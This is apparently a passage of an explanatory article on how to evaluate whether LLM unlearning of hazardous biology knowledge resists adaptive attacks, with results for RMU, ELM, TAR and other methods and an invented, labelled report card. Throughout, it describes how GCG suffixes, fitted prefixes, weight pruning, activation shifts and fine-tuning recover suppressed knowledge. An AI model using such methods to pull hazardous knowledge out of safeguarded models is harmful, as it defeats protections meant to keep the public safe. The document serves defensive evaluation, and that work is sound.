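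They unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama 3 8B Instruct with eight methods and saved eight versions of the model during each run. They also included one public model, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt, including suffixes found by GCG and a prompt written by hand. They also tampered with each model in six ways. Three were shifting the embeddings, shifting the activations at one layer and pruning 15% of the weights. The other three were fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers, and using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices, on either biology papers or Wikipedia text.

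The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions for some of the methods. The results are for the version of each model that best combined forgetting with general ability. Representation Rerouting trains a model to make its activations on forget-set text orthogonal to the original ones. The last column is a score for written answers on general topics.

| Model | Static test | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers (out of 10) |
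|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

ELM had the lowest score on the static test and the highest after tampering. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it had left the model barely able to write.

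Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the differences in how much unlearned knowledge the 11 attacks recovered, and the prompt attacks were especially alike. An evaluator therefore learns more from a few dissimilar attacks than from a dozen similar prompts.

Che and colleagues then treated the prompt attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks. Models that leaked more under tampering (shifted embeddings or activations, pruned weights, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia) also tended to leak more under prompt attacks. They fitted a simple linear model to predict the success of the best prompt attack and tested it on unlearning methods left out of the fit. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering.

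Two attacks that fine-tuned the models on biology text, one with LoRA and one on all the weights, predicted less well but usually recovered more. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute attacked the models with prompts they had kept secret from the rest of the team. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat these secret prompts on 60 of the 65 models.

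If fine-tuning recovers little from a model, the developer thus has some reason to expect that prompts will recover little too. This estimate is usually cautious, because fine-tuning tends to recover more than prompts do, but five of the 65 models leaked more under the Institute's prompts. All 65 also came from a single base model, and most were successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases.

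The prompt attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The best one brought the RMU model to 34%, but the prefix that Łucki and colleagues designed for RMU reached 53.9% on Zephyr, close to the 57% that Che and colleagues got by tampering. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, a multi-turn attack often did better than tampering. A method like TAR, which trains specifically against fine-tuning, could in principle resist fine-tuning and still fail against a prompt attack.

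### Before the first attack

The evaluator should first write down the claim being tested. Carlini and colleagues say the claim should specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, "The model has forgotten virology" is too vague. A testable version would be "Someone who sends our hosted model up to 1,000 queries about a fact, and sees only the text of its replies, will get the fact no more often than from a model that was never trained on the documents."

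An attack that edits the weights can't refute that claim, because it requires access the claim doesn't cover. Its success can still give the developer reason to think a prompt attack may exist, and it is directly relevant to any plan to release the weights.

The claim also needs to state the attack budget. For prompts, this is the number of queries per question and the number of fresh starts the search gets. For fine-tuning, it is the number of examples, training steps and settings. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026), a framework for models that read images as well as text, recommends reporting recovery at several budgets. Otherwise, a method that fails after 16 training steps and one that fails after 5,000 would both count as broken.

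Next, the evaluator should check the attacks by running them on the original model, before any unlearning. In Che and colleagues' tests, that model scored 70% without the attacks and 71% to 75% under the best of them. If an attack had lowered its score to 30%, a low score for an unlearned model under the same attack would not be evidence of unlearning.

That check shows only that an attack does no damage. To find out whether the attack can recover hidden knowledge, the evaluator needs a model that certainly still has it. Deeb and Roger made one by keeping invented birthdays in layers that unlearning couldn't change. A model trained only to refuse is an easier substitute.

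The scoring measure also needs to be tested for whether it can detect the target knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained one group of models on the target facts and another without them, then tested how well 13 measures could tell the two groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classification accuracy scored only 0.60. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, scored 0.91, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test scored 0.99, partly because it compares each model with a retrained reference. These figures come from one dataset and one 7-billion-parameter model, so an evaluator should repeat the test instead of copying the ranking.

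### Fitting and tuning

Public attacks are a reasonable starting point, but Carlini and colleagues warn that running them with default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. They advise asking why the new method might make existing attacks fail.

The evaluator should form a testable hypothesis about how the unlearning method works. If the method seems to work like RMU, removing one direction from the activations should restore the answers, and removing a random direction shouldn't. If the evaluator thinks the method suppresses only the first word of each answer, supplying that word should bring back the rest. If the answers don't return as predicted, the evaluator has probably misunderstood the method and should try another explanation before concluding that the method removed the knowledge.

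Each attack then needs tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They were testing whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering, but the same procedure suits unlearning. They kept the combination that produced the most harmful replies while lowering a general knowledge score by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search sometimes selected models that complied with everything but had lost much of their ability to help. Even with the limit, at least one attack pushed all 21 models above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

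When an evaluator tries 40 attack settings and reports the best score, that score tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. If all 40 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about ten points too high on 100 test questions and about three points too high on 1,000. The evaluator should therefore choose the settings on one set of questions and report the score on another.

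An adaptive evaluation should use three separate sets of data: one for fitting the attack, one for tuning it and one for the final test. Che and colleagues fitted their prompts and activation changes to 64 biology questions kept out of the test, then applied each one unchanged to every test question, so it couldn't contain the answers. For one prompt attack, they inserted the optimised text between the question and its four options, so the text was optimised without the options and couldn't include hints about them.

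### Controls and the worst case

The evaluator should also run every attack on a model that was never exposed to the unlearned material, with the same budget and a separate search for attack settings. For fine-tuning attacks, this separates knowledge the attack recovers from knowledge it teaches, as in the TOFU experiments. Che and colleagues had no such model, so their tampering scores may include some teaching. But teaching can't explain much of their most striking result, in which a single training step on 64 papers from the retain set raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

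When several attacks work, the evaluator has to combine them. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), an early guide for image classifiers, warns against reporting only the attack with the highest average success rate. In the worst case, when each attack works on different examples, that figure understates the combined success rate by almost 100 percentage points.

Taking the best attack for each question corrects this but lets lucky guesses pile up. The never-exposed model gets the same number of lucky chances, so the useful figure is the difference:

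$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{a\in A}s_u(i,a)-\max_{a\in A}s_{\text{ref}}(i,a)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test questions, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $s_u(i,a)$ and $s_{\text{ref}}(i,a)$ are the scores of the unlearned and never-exposed models on question $i$ under attack $a$. To estimate the uncertainty in $E$, the evaluator can repeatedly resample the test questions with replacement and recompute $E$ each time. This captures variation from the choice of questions but not from the unlearning, so the developer should also repeat the unlearning with different random seeds.

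A report should give $E$ alongside a measure of what the model can still do. Chen and colleagues ask for the change in performance on a matched set of control questions under every attack, which shows whether the attack recovered the target facts or repaired a damaged model. General tests can miss damage to knowledge near the forgotten topic. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with harmless questions close to the hazardous ones and with attempts to extract the forgotten material.

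Chen and colleagues' reporting rules for prompt attacks require the access level, the query budget, the number of restarts and the success rate of each variant. They treat supplying the opening words of an answer as a separate kind of access and exclude those words from the score. They also forbid pooling results from attacks that assume different kinds of attacker. If a pasted template succeeds 5% of the time and a search that needs the weights succeeds 95% of the time, the 50% average doesn't describe either threat.

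Their own summary table breaks this last rule. It averages the results of quantisation, relearning, jailbreaks, membership inference and other tests into one robustness score. Gradient ascent ranks first at 0.881, although it cuts the model's general usefulness score from about 0.42 to 0.066. The model that had unlearned nothing scores 0.759 for robustness, and the one that never saw the forget set scores 0.776. Because these two scores are so close, the average is little use for judging whether unlearning worked.

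### An invented report card

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has unlearned hazardous biology from a model with 8 billion parameters and wants to release the weights. The developer claims that an attacker who fine-tunes the model for up to 50 steps, or searches for prompts within a stated budget, will learn nothing beyond what they could learn from a model that was never exposed to the material. The developer has trained such a model by leaving out the relevant documents. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 four-option questions that were not used for fitting or tuning.

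| Invented test | Original | Unlearned | Never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test | 70 | 26 | 34 |
| Public suffix attack, default settings | 41 | 27 | 29 |
| Prefix fitted to the unlearning method | 69 | 47 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless papers, one setting | 70 | 30 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless papers, best of 40 settings | 71 | 61 | 37 |
| Fine-tuning on other forgotten questions, best of 40 settings | 75 | 68 | 56 |
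| Best of the three tuned attacks for each question | 84 | 80 | 66 |

The unlearned model scores 26% on the static test, one point above guessing, while the never-exposed model scores 34% because ordinary biology is enough to answer some of the questions. Missing knowledge doesn't explain why the unlearned model scores lower, which suggests that it breaks down or avoids the right answer when the topic comes up. Without the never-exposed model for comparison, the 26% would look like complete forgetting.

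The public suffix attack raises the unlearned model's score by only one point, but it also lowers the original model's score from 70% to 41%. Because the suffix impairs even a model that can answer the questions, the small increase is not evidence of robustness, and the evaluator should discard the result.

The fitted prefix gives the first good evidence of suppression, bringing the unlearned model to 47%, 12 points above the never-exposed model. Finding the prefix required access to the weights, but once someone published it, anyone could paste it into a chat window, so it would concern the developer even if the model stayed on a private server.

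With a single setting, fine-tuning on harmless papers recovers almost nothing, and an evaluator who stopped there would report that the method resists fine-tuning. Searching over 40 settings raises the unlearned model's score to 61%. The never-exposed model reaches only 37% with the same effort, so the papers taught it little. The unlearned model has therefore regained 24 of the 34 points by which the original model beats the never-exposed one, or about 70%.

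Training on other forgotten questions gives a higher score, 68%, but it is weaker evidence that the model retained the knowledge. The same training raises the never-exposed model to 56%, so much of the gain comes from what the questions teach. Without that control, an evaluator would probably have reported 68% as the main result.

The last row combines the three tuned attacks, which all need the weights, so it doesn't mix different threats. The never-exposed model scores 66% when it also gets three chances at each question, so the combined score of 80% doesn't show complete recovery, though it may look that way. The difference is 14 points, give or take about 4. This is smaller than the 24 points from one attack because the never-exposed model gains so much from extra guesses. The developer should report both differences. The combined score would be more informative with written answers,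 where guesses rarely succeed.

The report card should also include scores for the abilities the model was meant to retain. Suppose that unlearning lowered the model's general knowledge score from 64% to 60%, and that the score stayed at 59% or 60% under the three tuned attacks. The attacks then can't have recovered the dangerous knowledge by repairing general damage to the model. Suppose also that accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 72% to 41%. The method would have hidden the dangerous material without removing it, so the developer's claim about released weights would be false. It would also have made the model much less useful for harmless biology.

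### Cost and comparison between papers

The strongest attacks are often among those that need the least compute. Che and colleagues report that their GCG attack took between 5,120 and 25,600 passes through the model, plus a few dozen to compute gradients. They report that fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 50. In the invented example, trying 40 settings for each of two fine-tuning attacks on three models takes 240 runs and at most 12,000 steps.

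The never-exposed model costs far more if the knowledge came from the original training. Developers who can't afford one need a substitute, such as questions about invented biology in the same format. The evaluation also takes a lot of time from somebody skilled enough to work out how a method hides knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues' experience with image classifiers suggests that a standard set of attacks can't replace that work.

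Results from different papers are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues looked at how the developers of four well-known defences had tested them, and concluded that the tests differed too much to show which defence was better. They also cite a review of work on protecting open models, in which developers often reported that a defence had withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best lasted only several hundred when outsiders attacked such defences. Gupta and colleagues describe the same problem in unlearning, where researchers often test each method with different models, data and measures.

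A shared set of attacks with a fixed budget would make methods comparable, but developers would soon tune their methods to pass it. Each paper should therefore report results from the shared attacks and, separately, from the best attack fitted to its own method. It should also list the attacks that failed, with their budgets, so that others know what remains untried. Releasing the unlearned model, as Che and colleagues did with 64 of theirs, lets others try new attacks later.

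### Keeping the static test as a filter

A static test needs only one short run per question. If the unlearned model answers plain questions about the material it was meant to forget much better than a model that was never trained on it, unlearning has failed and there is no need to pay for an adaptive attack.

Chen and colleagues use ordinary tests in this way. They trained 150 configurations of ten unlearning methods, chose one version of each method by its forgetting and usefulness scores, and ran the attacks only on those ten. This also means that no model was chosen because it happened to resist the attacks. However, they used the same questions to choose the models and to report their ordinary scores, which they acknowledge may make those scores too favourable.

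The filter is much better for rejecting models than for ranking those that pass. In Che and colleagues' tests, a developer who picked the model with the lowest static score would have chosen ELM and released a model from which fine-tuning could recover everything. The pass mark should be the never-exposed model's score, because a pass mark of 25%, the score expected from guessing, would favour models that break down whenever the topic comes up.
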